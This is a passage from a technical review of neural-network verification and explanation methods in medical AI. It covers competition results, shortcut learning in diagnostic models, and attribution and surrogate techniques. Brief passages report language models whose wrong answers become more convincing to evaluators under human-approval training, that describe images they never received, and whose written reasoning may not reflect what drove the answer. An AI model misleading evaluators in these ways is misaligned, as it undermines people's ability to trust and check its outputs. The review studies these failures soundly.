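An annual competition measures the tools' progress. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports eight teams and 25 sets of problems. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports eleven teams and 30 sets. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track. It proved the requirement in 1,982 of them and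 found a counterexample in the other 1,182, so a high rate of settled problems does not mean that the networks were safe.

A network's size is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 requirements on an image classifier with 138 million parameters, including some that let a single pixel vary and others that let every pixel vary. It solved only 61.5 per cent of 200 problems on two vision transformers with fewer than 80,000 parameters each, though the comparison is slightly unfair because the transformer set excluded easy cases. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200, but it gave wrong answers on ten problems elsewhere. The transformer set is also poorly suited to exposing false proofs, because it excluded images with known counterexamples.

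Developers can train a network to make proofs about it easier. One such network in the competition classified 83.5 per cent of small photographs correctly, and α,β-CROWN could prove that 66.0 per cent were classified both correctly and robustly when each pixel could change by up to 2 steps out of 255. The figures were 57.2 and 35.5 per cent for a network of the same design trained for changes of up to 8 steps. Across six networks of this kind, 5 per cent of 60,000 checks were still unfinished after 1,000 seconds each.

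The verifiers also have bugs, and one competition entrant returned 955 incorrect results or invalid counterexamples. The competition's organisers hope eventually to require each tool to output a proof that another program can check, much as Duede and Davey propose for mathematics. Ladner and colleagues still call neural network verification an open problem.

### The specification gap

The hospital's main obstacle, writing down P, would remain even with faster tools. This is easy for a mark in a known corner of the image, because P can fix every pixel outside the corner at its original value and let those inside take any value. A verifier could then prove that the lesion model's diagnosis of this image never changes under P, and would find a counterexample for the mark model. This is stronger than editing in one mark by hand, because the proof covers every possible mark in that corner. However,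 it covers only one image, and someone must first suspect that the corner matters.

Most requirements that matter to a hospital can't be translated into formulas over pixels. For example, nobody has a formula that identifies every image showing the disease, or pairs of images that differ only in the patient's race. Konrad and colleagues therefore describe formal checks as decisive only within a specified formal system.

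Researchers recognise the problem. *The CAISAR Platform* (2025) observes that work has concentrated on local robustness, and calls for specification languages that can express more meaningful properties. Cordeiro and colleagues complain that the standard language of the time could not compare several networks or state conditions on hidden neurons. The 2026 competition adopted a new version that allows requirements involving more than one network. A richer language is useful, but it does not define race in terms of pixels.

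One way round the gap is to use a second network to translate. A set of problems in the 2026 competition places an image generator in front of a classifier of handwritten digits. The generator's inputs control how far a digit is slanted, so P can constrain the slant while the generator produces the pixels. The best tools settled all 72 problems, proving 64 and finding counterexamples to 8. An engineer could try the same with a generator that redraws an X-ray as another scanner would have taken it. The proof would then cover the images the generator produces. The engineer would still have to test whether a real scanner produces the same images, subject to the limits of testing.

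A set of problems about text has a similar weakness. Its designers turned sentences, some of them medical questions to chatbots, into lists of 30 numbers, and drew a box around the lists for each sentence and its paraphrases. A classifier had to treat everything in a box alike. The two best tools proved this for 418 boxes and found counterexamples in 662. But a list inside a box need not correspond to any sentence, so it is unclear how many of the 662 failures a user could encounter.

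### When to override a prediction

A doctor who uses the model faces a version of the verifier's problem with each patient. When her own reading differs from the model's prediction, she must choose between them. She over-relies on the model if she accepts a wrong prediction that she would otherwise have corrected, and under-relies on it if she rejects a correct prediction in favour of her own mistake.

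To continue the invented example, suppose the doctor alone is right for 85 per cent of patients, her errors are independent of the model's, and her hospital has bought the mark model.

| | First hospital (mark follows the disease) | Second hospital (mark is random) |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor always accepts the prediction | 95% correct | 50% correct |
| Doctor always keeps her own reading | 85% correct | 85% correct |
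| Doctor always picks the right one of the two | 99% correct | 93% correct |
| How often the model is right when they disagree | 77% | 15% |

The last row shows that when she and the model disagree, she should defer to it at the first hospital and overrule it at the second. She would lose ten points by under-relying on the model at the first hospital and 35 by over-relying on it at the second. Yet the screen shows her the same thing in both places. The most useful thing she could know about the patient in front of her is whether the model would still report disease if the mark were absent.

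Without that answer, she has to use indirect signs, such as the model's track record. Like any test result, that record comes from particular patients and may not hold for others. It also may not hold after a software update. In the kidney study, networks with nearly the same score changed their decisions on different patients, so a doctor who had learned over months where one version went wrong could be misled by its replacement.

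The model's stated confidence is another sign of whether to trust its output, but the two eye-disease networks show its weakness. Their probabilities were about equally trustworthy on familiar cameras but not on the new one. A doctor most needs the confidence figure in unfamiliar cases, where nobody has checked it.

She might also notice that she and the model are disagreeing more often. In the example, they disagree in 18.5 per cent of cases at the first hospital and 50 per cent at the second, a difference she would notice within a few weeks. But if one in 20 patients at the first hospital were scanned on a machine that left the mark at random, the overall rate would rise only to about 20 per cent. She would be unlikely to notice that increase, and for those patients she would be deferring to a model that was right in 15 per cent of its disagreements with her.

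When a system answers in prose, its user may judge a prediction by how convincing it sounds. This is risky because training language models on human approval can make their wrong answers more convincing to evaluators, at least on complex questions and programming tasks, according to a finding that Konrad and colleagues cite.

They also describe a field experiment in which management consultants worked faster and better with an AI system on many assignments. On one complex assignment beyond the system's ability, those who used it were 19 percentage points less likely to reach a correct solution than those who worked without it. One would expect this pattern from over-reliance, but the figure alone does not show how many of the errors came from accepting the system's answer. Because the participants were consultants rather than doctors reading scans, the size of the effect may not carry over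 to medicine. The experiment does show that having a person check the output is not always a safeguard. Developers often display an explanation beside a prediction to help users decide when to trust it, and researchers have tested in trials whether this helps clinicians.

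## Medical models that relied on the wrong causes

Real medical networks have relied on features much like the scanner mark used by the hospital's fictional mark model. Most scores in these cases are AUCs (areas under the receiver operating characteristic curve). An AUC is the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen patient with a condition a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

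### Asthma and the risk of dying from pneumonia

In the mid-1990s, a large research project trained models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler method that adds up a weighted contribution from each feature. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou et al., 2015) recounts that the project also tried a less accurate system that learned readable rules. One of its rules was that patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying.

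In the data, asthmatic patients with pneumonia did die less often than other pneumonia patients, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care and the treatment there was very effective. A hospital that sent them home because the model predicted a low risk would have taken away the treatment that was keeping them alive.

The rule-based system had learned the pattern, so the researchers inferred that the neural networks had too. They did not check this, though they could have by switching the asthma input on and off. They also knew several ways to fix the problem, but rejected the networks because they could not tell what else needed fixing. For instance, if pregnant women also received aggressive treatment, a network could have learned that pregnancy lowers risk. Testing at a second hospital would probably not have exposed the asthma error, because other hospitals also give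 asthmatic patients special care.

Caruana and colleagues later returned to one of the project's datasets, with 14,199 patients and 46 features. Their model's risk score is a constant plus a sum of separate functions,

Σⱼ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ),

each of which depends on only one or two features, so a doctor can inspect it as a graph. The AUC was 0.857, against 0.843 for logistic regression. The model again gave asthma a protective effect, and it did the same for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, which the researchers suspected had a similar explanation. An expert can delete or redraw any of these graphs. Accuracy on held-out patients cannot confirm that the repair is right, because those patients received the same care as the patients in the training data.

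### X-rays that reveal the hospital

*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) describes a network trained on chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health and Mount Sinai Hospital in New York. The network's AUC for pneumonia was 0.931 on new images from the same two sources, but 0.815 on images from a hospital network in Indiana.

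The likely reason was that 34.2 per cent of the Mount Sinai images showed pneumonia, compared with 1.2 per cent of the NIH images. Ranking patients by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861. Within a single hospital, where knowing the hospital does not help, the network's AUC was only 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at NIH.

A second network, trained to recognise the hospital, was right for more than 99.9 per cent of images from either source. One clue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the picture to mark left or right. Erasing the token would not have hidden the hospital, because on average 36 of the 49 regions of an NIH image were each enough for the network to identify it with at least 95 per cent certainty. Another network separated Mount Sinai's ward patients from its emergency patients without a mistake in 6,254 images. The researchers had to look through the images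 themselves to notice that the two departments used different makes of scanner and that the emergency images had inverted colours.

Zech and colleagues tested whether the pneumonia network used the hospital to predict disease, since a network's ability to recognise the hospital does not prove that it did. They built training sets of 20,000 patients, half from Mount Sinai and half from NIH, with an overall pneumonia rate of 5 per cent. When both hospitals had that rate, the AUC was 0.739 on new images from the two hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. When the rate was 9.9 per cent at Mount Sinai and 0.1 per cent at NIH, the AUC rose to 0.899 at the two hospitals and fell to 0.641 in Indiana. This is good evidence that the link between hospital and disease inflated the score, although Indiana had only 39 images with pneumonia and its figures have wide margins of error.

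### COVID-19 detectors

Early in the pandemic, several groups reported networks that accurately detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained networks in the same way. The positive images came from a collection of 408 gathered from journal figures and websites, and the negative images came from NIH's collection of 112,120, so any systematic difference between the two collections predicted the diagnosis perfectly.

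The networks performed well on held-out images from these collections but lost half of that performance on images from Spain. Simpler models did no better, and results did not improve when the researchers counted as positive only the Spanish images in which a radiologist had noted signs of the disease. The researchers then used explanation methods, which highlighted the letters that mark left and right and the position of the shoulders.

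DeGrave and colleagues edited images to test both suspicions. When they swapped the markers in one pair of images, the network's predicted odds of COVID-19 rose about a millionfold for the negative image and fell by a factor of about 280 for the positive one. Swapping random patches of the same size almost never had as large an effect. Moving the shoulders of a negative image to its top corners raised the predicted odds about 700-fold.

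They conclude that genuine signs of disease accounted for only a minority of the networks' performance. The edits show that the markers and shoulders affected particular predictions, but the overall share is an inference. It depends partly on the possibility that some shortcuts also work at new hospitals and so raise scores on outside data. The patient's sex may be one, since networks can recognise it in X-rays from anywhere and infection rates may differ between men and women.

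Better data collection removes some of these problems. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks designed to detect specific differences between positive and negative images. These networks detected differences in sharpness and contrast in COVIDx, an early public dataset, but not in three datasets that medical professionals had curated. One of the three came from BIMCV, the Spanish project that also supplied DeGrave and colleagues' positive images. Networks trained on BIMCV images had still performed poorly on data from elsewhere, so a dataset without these two shortcuts may contain others.

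### Race and diet

Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race from medical images, which radiologists widely assume they cannot do themselves. The AUC was 0.91 to 0.99 on X-rays, 0.87 to 0.96 on chest CT scans and 0.81 on mammograms, and performance held up on data from other hospitals.

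The researchers tested possible causes but could not explain how the networks identified a patient's race. Body-mass index alone predicted race with an AUC of 0.55, and a model that combined age, sex, disease and body build reached only 0.65. Removing information about bone density from the X-rays made little difference. In most cases, one-ninth of an image was almost as informative as the whole, so a developer cannot remove the information by blanking out one region. The study shows that information about race is available to diagnostic networks, but not that any of them uses it.

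Race may be easier to predict from some kinds of medical images than from others. In *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging*, networks predicted age and sex accurately from ultrasound videos of the heart, and did so across institutions. Their predictions of race were less accurate and transferred poorly to other institutions, and the experiments suggested that these predictions depended on known factors that differ between racial groups in the data.

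In 2024, Brandon Hill and colleagues deliberately chose a task with no plausible medical basis. They used knee X-rays from a large osteoarthritis study to predict whether patients avoided refried beans or beer, according to Dartmouth Health, whose researchers led the work. Health Imaging's *How AI 'cheating' could impact algorithm reliability* reports AUCs of 0.63 for beans and 0.73 for beer. An AUC of 0.63 is not much better than guessing, but 0.73 is about what Zech and colleagues' network achieved for pneumonia at NIH.

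When Hill's team removed differences in hospital site or X-ray manufacturer, the networks learned other patterns. Koback, Hill and colleagues (2024) found that patients and outcomes varied between the clinical centres and warned that a network could use the centre as a shortcut. The networks might also have predicted beer drinking partly from the patient's sex, if men and women in the study drank differently. The experiment is a good reason not to take a moderately high AUC as evidence of a medical connection, but it does not identify a single hidden cause.

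### Foundation models in pathology and radiology

Developers now often start from a foundation model, a large network already trained on a broad collection of images, and adapt it to a particular task. *SHORTKIT-ML* warns that a shortcut in the foundation model can spread to many systems built on it.

De Jong and colleagues (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, examined ten models for images of tissue samples. Laboratories stain and process tissue differently, which leaves traces in the images. According to a summary in *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025), the researchers could predict the medical centre with 93 to 99 per cent accuracy from the features of nine of the models. They also measured the strength of each model's biological features relative to features of the centre. Only Virchow2 scored above 1, the level above which biological features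 dominate, and it did so only slightly.

De Jong and colleagues then looked at cancer classifiers built on these models. They found that the errors were not random and attributed them to images of other cancer types from the same centre. This connects the centre's trace to actual mistakes, although the evidence is a pattern of errors rather than the result of changing that trace in an image.

*PANDA-PLUS-Bench* also reports a later comparison of 20 models by Kömen and colleagues, which found none fully robust. Models with more training data tended to be more robust (correlation 0.692). Standardising the stain colours and adjusting the models' internal features for differences between centres did not eliminate the loss of performance between centres.

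Researchers can now change a medical variable directly in chest X-rays using *RoentMod*, an image generator that adds a chosen disease to a real X-ray. Its developers added one disease to X-rays with no abnormal findings and compared the scores that existing models, including foundation models, gave before and after. Adding one disease often raised the predicted probability of others. They also trained their own model on edited images, but adding oedema (fluid in the lungs) still raised its score for pneumonia.

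This resembles do(oedema = 1), but how closely depends on the generator. If the generator also alters something else that usually accompanies oedema, the pneumonia score may be changing in response to that. Some diseases also look alike on an X-ray, so a small rise in the score for a related disease could be reasonable.

A cruder approach is to cover part of an image. *Mask of Truth* used this method and found strong evidence that chest X-ray networks used irrelevant areas. The scores under masking showed no sign of a shortcut in networks that detect glaucoma in photographs of the eye. However, the paper cautions that masking would not reveal whether a network uses the wrong feature within the correct region.

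### Medical questions without the image

Multimodal language models accept text and images, and developers often test them on multiple-choice questions that combine a patient's history with a scan or photograph. Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Readiness*, gave six models questions from two medical journals, NEJM and JAMA, with and without the images. They also selected 175 NEJM questions that clinicians agreed nobody could answer without the image. Guessing would get 20 per cent of these right. The table shows the percentage of questions that three of the models, all since superseded, answered correctly.

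| Model | NEJM, with image / without | JAMA, with image / without | 175 selected questions, with image / without |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 80.9 / 67.6 | 86.6 / 82.9 | 66.3 / 37.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.0 / 65.0 | 84.8 / 74.9 | 67.4 / 37.1 |
| OpenAI o3 | 80.9 / 67.0 | 84.8 / 82.7 | 61.7 / 37.7 |

A model can legitimately score well without the image when the text contains useful clues. A history of fever and a productive cough makes pneumonia likely, and a good doctor would use it too. High scores on the 175 selected questions are more troubling because their text was supposed to contain no such clues. GPT-4o, an older model, scored only 3.4 per cent on them without the image because it often refused to answer, which is arguably the best response.

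To find out what the models were using, Gu and colleagues replaced the wrong options with irrelevant ones from other questions. When they replaced all four, GPT-5's score without the image fell from 37.7 per cent to 20 per cent. With the image, its score rose from 66.3 per cent to 90.9 per cent, presumably because the new options were easy to rule out. The original options had evidently helped GPT-5 answer without the image. When the text asks only "What is the diagnosis?", a model may be able to identify a question from its training data by the options alone, but the result also fits other explanations, such as guessing the most common disease on the list.

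Gu and colleagues also took 40 questions and swapped each image for one that matched a wrong option, making that option correct. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3 to 51.7 per cent, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 80.8 to 47.5. They took this as a sign of brittle associations between images and answers, but acknowledged that the new images may have been harder. A model that ignored the images would have kept giving the old answers and scored close to zero, so these models must have used them some of the time.

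*Are Large Vision Language Models Truly Grounded in Medical Images?* (2025) describes a similar experiment with Italian clinical questions. Substituting an incorrect image lowered accuracy by 2.4 to 27.9 percentage points, depending on the model. Here the correct answer stayed the same, so a small drop suggests the model relied mainly on the text.

More recent models have the same problem. Asadi and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, found that leading models readily produced detailed descriptions of images they had not been given, including signs of disease. The models also scored highly on medical benchmarks without images, retaining 70 to 99 per cent of their accuracy according to *NeuroQA* (2026). When Asadi and colleagues told the models that they had no image and should guess, scores dropped markedly. The available information was the same in both conditions, so a benchmark score can depend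 on whether the prompt implies that there is an image. If a scan failed to upload, a doctor might receive a fluent report with no warning that the image was missing.

Benchmark designers can reduce the clues in the text, but removing them all is difficult. *NeuroQA*, a set of questions about brain MRI scans, balances its yes-or-no answers, spreads the correct options evenly across positions and omits names that reveal where a scan came from. Accuracy without the images was still 49.4 per cent, against 39.5 for chance, although this gap was the smallest among the benchmarks its designers compared. Clinicians averaged 48.9 per cent on a sample of 100 questions.

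### How researchers found the causes

To make these discoveries, researchers needed something from outside the model, such as another hospital's data, an interpretable model of the same patients, or a suspicion to test. None of the discoveries came from tracing a computation through a network's weights.

| Case | What exposed the problem | Evidence about the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Asthma, Caruana and colleagues | A readable model | Inferred for the neural networks |
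| Hospital, Zech and colleagues | Images from a third source | Intervention on the training data |
| COVID-19, DeGrave and colleagues | Images from other hospitals | Intervention on individual images |
| Race, Gichoya and colleagues | A deliberate search | Several causes excluded, none identified |
| Diet, Hill and colleagues | A deliberately implausible task | Inferred |
| Tissue samples, De Jong and colleagues | Prediction of the centre from model features | Inferred from the pattern of errors |
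| Edited X-rays, *RoentMod* | Adding one disease | Intervention, if the edits are clean |
| Missing images, Gu and colleagues | Removing the image | Intervention, but the exact clue is inferred |

Researchers tested a cause by intervention in four of the eight cases, and they identified a specific shortcut with much confidence in only two of those. Their methods also have different weaknesses. Testing a network on data from other hospitals can reveal that it relies on features specific to one hospital, but will miss a shortcut that exists at all of them. Zech and colleagues give the example of chest tubes, which doctors use to treat a collapsed lung. A network that detects the tube could score well at every hospital and still miss the untreated patients who most need a diagnosis.

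### Selected failures and prospective trials

These cases do not show how often medical models fail this way, because researchers looked for problems where they expected them, and a striking failure is easier to publish than an uneventful audit. The studies also include less alarming results. In two of Zech and colleagues' five comparisons, performance at the outside hospital was not significantly worse, and Gu and colleagues found modest improvement across model generations even under their stress tests.

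Some opaque systems have also done well in prospective trials, which follow patients after the system comes into use. In the Swedish MASAI trial, researchers randomly assigned more than 100,000 women either to standard breast screening, with two radiologists reading each mammogram, or to screening in which a deep learning system's risk score determined whether one or two radiologists read it. Screening with the system found more cancers with over 40 per cent fewer readings. Random assignment makes this good evidence that the network and radiologists together produced a benefit in that screening programme, even though nobody can fully explain how the network reaches its scores.

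A good average result can also hide errors in a small group of patients. According to *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?*, only 7 per cent of 41 randomised trials of machine learning reported details of performance errors. A trial of the 1990s pneumonia networks might have revealed their mistake about asthma, but only after the hospital had sent some asthmatic patients home.

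## Explanations produced after training

Developers usually leave a trained network unchanged and run a separate procedure to explain its predictions. The procedure may score the input features, fit a simpler model that imitates the network, or alter the input so that the prediction changes. Language models can also write out reasons for their answers. These are all post-hoc explanations. The doctor at the first hospital needs one that shows whether the model depends on the scanner mark.

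### Scores for input features

A feature attribution method scores each input's contribution to one prediction. For an image, the scores form a heatmap, also called a saliency map. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review of 51 studies with clinicians, found attribution methods in 37 of them.

The simplest score of a pixel's importance is the gradient, which measures how fast the output would change if that pixel changed slightly and the others stayed the same. The gradient can be close to zero even for a feature that matters a great deal. If a network already gives pneumonia a probability near 100%, fading the lesion slightly may barely change that probability, even though erasing the lesion would reverse the diagnosis.

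Shapley values, which come from game theory, compare the output with and without a feature. The difference may depend on which other features are present, so the method averages it over every order in which one could add the features. For two features a and b, the value of a is

φₐ = ½ [v(a) − v(∅)] + ½ [v(a, b) − v(b)].

Here v(a) is the output when a has its real value and b is "absent", which in practice means that b has some baseline value.

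In *Neural Network Attributions*, Chattopadhyay, Manupriya and colleagues (2019) discuss a model that multiplies its two inputs, y = a × b, with a baseline of 2 for each. If a = 3 and b = 5, the output is 4 with both inputs at baseline, 6 with only a changed, 10 with only b changed, and 15 with both changed. The Shapley value averages the increase from changing an input first and from changing it second, which gives ½ × 2 + ½ × 5 = 3.5 for a and ½ × 6 + ½ × 9 = 7.5 for b. These add up to the whole rise from 4 to 15. The gradients are 5 for a and 3 for b, which is the opposite ranking. Both results are correct, because the gradient measures the effect of a small change from the present values, while the Shapley value covers the whole change from the baseline.

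Integrated gradients also gives 3.5 and 7.5. This method averages the gradient along a straight line from the baseline to the input and multiplies the average by the distance moved. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) notes that these scores have an exact causal meaning, as the average effect of nudging one input along that line, but leave out much of the causal structure. For example, the score of 3.5 does not show that the effect of a depends on b.

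Shapley values also depend on how a feature's absence is defined. Suppose that half of all patients have a lesion, that the scanner mark appears exactly when the lesion does, and that the lesion model outputs 1 for a lesion and 0 otherwise. One rule replaces a missing feature with the value that usually accompanies the known one. The mark alone then implies a lesion, so v(mark) = 1, and for a patient with both features the formula gives the lesion and the mark 0.25 each. It gives the same values for the mark model, although the two models respond to different features.

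Another rule fills in the missing feature with its value from a randomly chosen patient. The lesion model's scores are then 0.5 for the lesion and 0 for the mark. These scores are right, but the calculation includes patients with a lesion and no mark, a combination that never occurs in the data, and the network may behave oddly on cases it has never seen. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a reporting checklist, asks researchers who use this rule on correlated features to acknowledge the problem.

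### Attribution as a causal effect

Chattopadhyay and colleagues object that integrated gradients let one input's score depend on the values of the others. In their example, raising b from 5 to 100 raises the score of a from 3.5 to about 51, though a is still 3. They define the attribution of an input as an average causal effect instead:

E[y | do(xᵢ = α)] − baseline,

where the baseline is the average of the first term over all the values that xᵢ could take. If a ranges evenly from 0 to 10 and b averages 20, the expected output under do(a = 3) is 60 and the baseline is 100. The attribution is therefore −40 for every case in which a = 3.

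This makes the intervention and the comparison explicit, and two networks that compute the same function always receive the same attributions. But the average doesn't show how the effect of a depends on b. Lowering a from 5 to 3 reduces the output by 10 when b is 5 and by 200 when b is 100, so −40 describes neither case. The old score of 51 arguably reflected the fact that a matters more when b is large. In Pearl's terms, the new definition addresses an interventional question about the model in general, while a doctor seeing a particular patient has a counterfactual question about that patient.

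The method also assumes that the inputs do not cause one another. Chattopadhyay and colleagues defend this assumption for images, since someone can paint over one part of a picture without changing the pixels next to it. It is less plausible for a medical record. *Towards Learning and Explaining Indirect Causal Effects in Neural Networks* (2023) drops the assumption and divides an input's total effect into a direct part and an indirect part that passes through other inputs. If a model adds a point for smoking and a point for each step of blood pressure, and smoking raises blood pressure by half a step, the direct effect of smoking is 1 and the total effect is 1.5. The extra half point depends on how much smoking raises patients' blood pressure, so an error in that estimate would make the explanation of the model wrong.

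None of these definitions describes the network's inner causal structure. Chattopadhyay and colleagues treat the whole network as a structural causal model, then eliminate the hidden units by substitution, leaving only inputs and outputs.

For images, the inputs are still pixels, so Dominici and colleagues' objection to questions about single pixels still applies. A bright patch over the lung may mean that the network responds to the lesion, to a chest tube or to the sharpness of the picture. *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations* (Bjøru, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues, 2025) describes TCAV, a method that uses concepts instead of pixels. A researcher trains a simple classifier to recognise a concept from the activations in one layer, and takes the classifier's coefficients as the concept's direction. She then calculates whether moving the activations slightly in that direction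 would raise the score for a diagnosis, and reports the share of images for which it would. If the concept usually occurs with something else in her examples, the direction may represent both.

### Testing heatmaps

A heatmap can look convincing regardless of what the network has learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) introduced two tests of whether heatmaps depend on the network at all. In one, they replaced the trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and compared the heatmaps before and after. In the other, they shuffled the training labels, trained a network until it had memorised more than 95 per cent of them, and compared its heatmaps with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

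Plain gradients and Grad-CAM, which produces a coarse map from the gradients at a late layer, passed the test of whether heatmaps change when the network's weights are randomized. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, failed because its heatmaps hardly changed. They also looked much like the output of an edge detector, which involves no training. Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. The outline of a bird remained visible after several layers were randomized, but the pattern of positive and negative scores disappeared almost immediately.

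Later researchers disputed what a pass or a failure means. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) repeated the weight test on images built to contain more than one object, with a label that depended on only one. Guided backpropagation now passed, so the original failure depended partly on the task. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, proved that a heatmap of pure noise scores very well because it doesn't resemble the map it replaces. They also pointed out that if the lower layers ignore a patch of grass, no change to the upper layers can make the output depend on it, so a faithful heatmap should stay partly the same. When they blurred the highlighted regions and measured the effect on the prediction, guided backpropagation did better than gradients.

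Researchers still run randomisation tests but expect less of them. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) uses weight randomisation as a complementary diagnostic, and *Playing the network backward* (2026) notes that sensitivity to the parameters does not imply faithfulness. The 2026 checklist includes at least one randomisation test and a separate measure of faithfulness.

The usual measure of faithfulness is a deletion test. A program removes patches of the image in order of their scores and records the network's confidence after each step. If the scores are faithful, confidence should fall quickly. In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) ran this test on a breast MRI classifier, using 116 test samples, seven kinds of heatmap and four ways of removing a patch. The table gives the average area under the confidence curve, where lower is better.

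| Way of removing a patch | Random order | Best heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Black, far darker than any real scan | 0.355 | 0.346 |
| White, far brighter than any real scan | 0.409 | 0.332 |
| Lowest intensity in that image | 0.476 | 0.323 |
| Blocking it inside the network | 0.512 | 0.336 |

When patches were blacked out in the order a heatmap ranked them, even the best heatmap was barely distinguishable from a random order. The classifier's confidence collapsed whichever patches were removed first, probably because the blackened image resembled nothing in the training data. Poolpol and colleagues prefer to block patches within the network's computation, which adds no artificial colour. Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout were the best two methods throughout, but their order depended on how patches were removed. On scans without a lesion, they scored about equally well but highlighted noticeably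 different areas, so a good score does not identify a single explanation. The classifier was right only 57 per cent of the time, and the ranking may differ for more accurate classifiers.

### Surrogate models

A surrogate is a simpler model trained to reproduce the network's predictions, so that users can read it instead of the network. LIME, a common method, builds a surrogate for a single case. It hides random parts of the image, records the network's output for each altered copy, and fits a weighted sum that predicts the output from which parts are visible. The weights serve as the explanation. Chattopadhyay and colleagues object that regression captures correlation rather than causation. This criticism seems too harsh here, because LIME chooses what to hide at random, as in an experiment. The altered copies are a more serious problem, since they may be as unlike real scans as the blackened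 MRI images.

Moreira, Bono and colleagues (2024), in *DiConStruct*, train a surrogate that is itself a structural causal model over named concepts. It works as follows:

1. Experts define the concepts, and the developers supply labels for them and a causal graph that connects them to the network's score.
2. A second neural network reads the input and computes an outside factor for each concept. Training pushes these factors to be independent of one another.
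3. The surrogate computes each concept from its outside factor and its parents in the graph, and computes the score from the score's parents.
4. Training reduces two errors together, one against the concept labels and the other against the original network's score.
5. To explain a case, the surrogate sets a concept to present or absent and recomputes the score. The change is that concept's attribution.

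In the simpler version, step 3 is a weighted sum of log-odds,

logit(cₖ) = bₖ + logit(uₖ) + Σⱼ wⱼₖ logit(cⱼ),

where uₖ is the outside factor and the sum runs over the parents of concept k. A user can therefore ask interventional and counterfactual questions of the surrogate, and the original network loses no accuracy because nobody has altered it.

Moreira and colleagues tested the method on photographs of birds and on an online retailer's fraud data. They measured fidelity as 1 minus the average difference between the surrogate's score and the network's. The simpler version had a fidelity of 94.3 per cent for birds and 96.6 per cent for a fraud network. A version whose weights vary from case to case reached 98.8 and 99.3 per cent, but it receives the network's own score as an input, which makes the higher figures less impressive.

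It is also doubtful whether the graph describes the network. In these experiments, Moreira and colleagues tried graphs from causal discovery algorithms as well as a trivial graph, and reported the ones that gave the best combination of fidelity and concept accuracy. An arrow from one concept to another therefore reflects a pattern in the data, and nobody checked whether the network computes the second concept from the first. Moreira and colleagues also call the attribution in step 5 a total effect, but they describe holding the other concepts fixed while recomputing the score, which would leave out any effect that passes through those concepts.

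The method also requires a complete list of concepts, which the researchers acknowledge is a strong assumption. If the hospital's list contained "lesion" but not "mark", and the two always occurred together, a surrogate could match every prediction of the mark model and attribute all of them to the lesion. Cynthia Rudin made the general objection in 2019 that an explanation model can perform almost identically to a black box while using completely different features. Adding concepts would not fully solve this problem. The earlier network with y = x + w and w = −0.7x has the same output as the surrogate y = 0.3x for every input, but only the network has a component that partly cancels x.

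### Counterfactual images

Given an image and a classifier, an image generator can redraw the image so that the classifier's verdict changes while as much as possible stays the same. This can show a change that is hard to express in pixels. A person then compares the two images and names the differences. The method does not need a list of concepts in advance, so it can expose a feature that nobody suspected.

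In 2023, Alex DeGrave and colleagues used this approach to audit five classifiers that distinguish melanoma from harmless lookalikes. Dermatologists examined the generated images and described what had changed. The classifiers responded to some features that dermatologists also use, such as the pattern of pigment in the lesion, and to others that they should have ignored, such as the texture of the surrounding skin and the colour balance of the photograph.

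A generated pair is good evidence that some difference between the two images affects the classifier. But if the generator darkens the lesion and warms the colours at once, the pair does not show which change mattered, and the audit would need more images that vary them separately. The audit also depends on what experts can see and describe. If the generator produces unrealistic skin, the audit may be testing the classifier on images it will never receive.

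Bjøru and colleagues would call these images contrastive rather than counterfactual. In Pearl's sense, a counterfactual requires a causal model of the concepts, since changing a patient's age, for instance, should also change whatever age affects. Their framework has three parts: a causal model of the concepts, a generator that turns concepts into an image, and the classifier. It scores a concept z by its probability of sufficiency,

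P(ŷ = 1 under do(z = 1) | z = 0, ŷ = 0).

The framework developed by Bjøru and colleagues could estimate, for example, the share of lesion-free patients classified as healthy for whom adding a lesion would have produced a positive verdict. The estimate is only as good as the causal model and the generator. When the causal model is only partly known, the framework gives a range instead of a single probability. So far, Bjøru and colleagues have demonstrated it on classifiers of celebrity faces.

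### Reasons written by language models

A language model's written reasoning is easier to read than a heatmap, but it is also an output of the network. Training can make the reasoning plausible without making it an accurate account of what produced the answer. Reasoning written before the answer is more likely to have influenced it, because that reasoning becomes part of the model's input. But parts of the prompt may still influence the answer without being mentioned in the reasoning.

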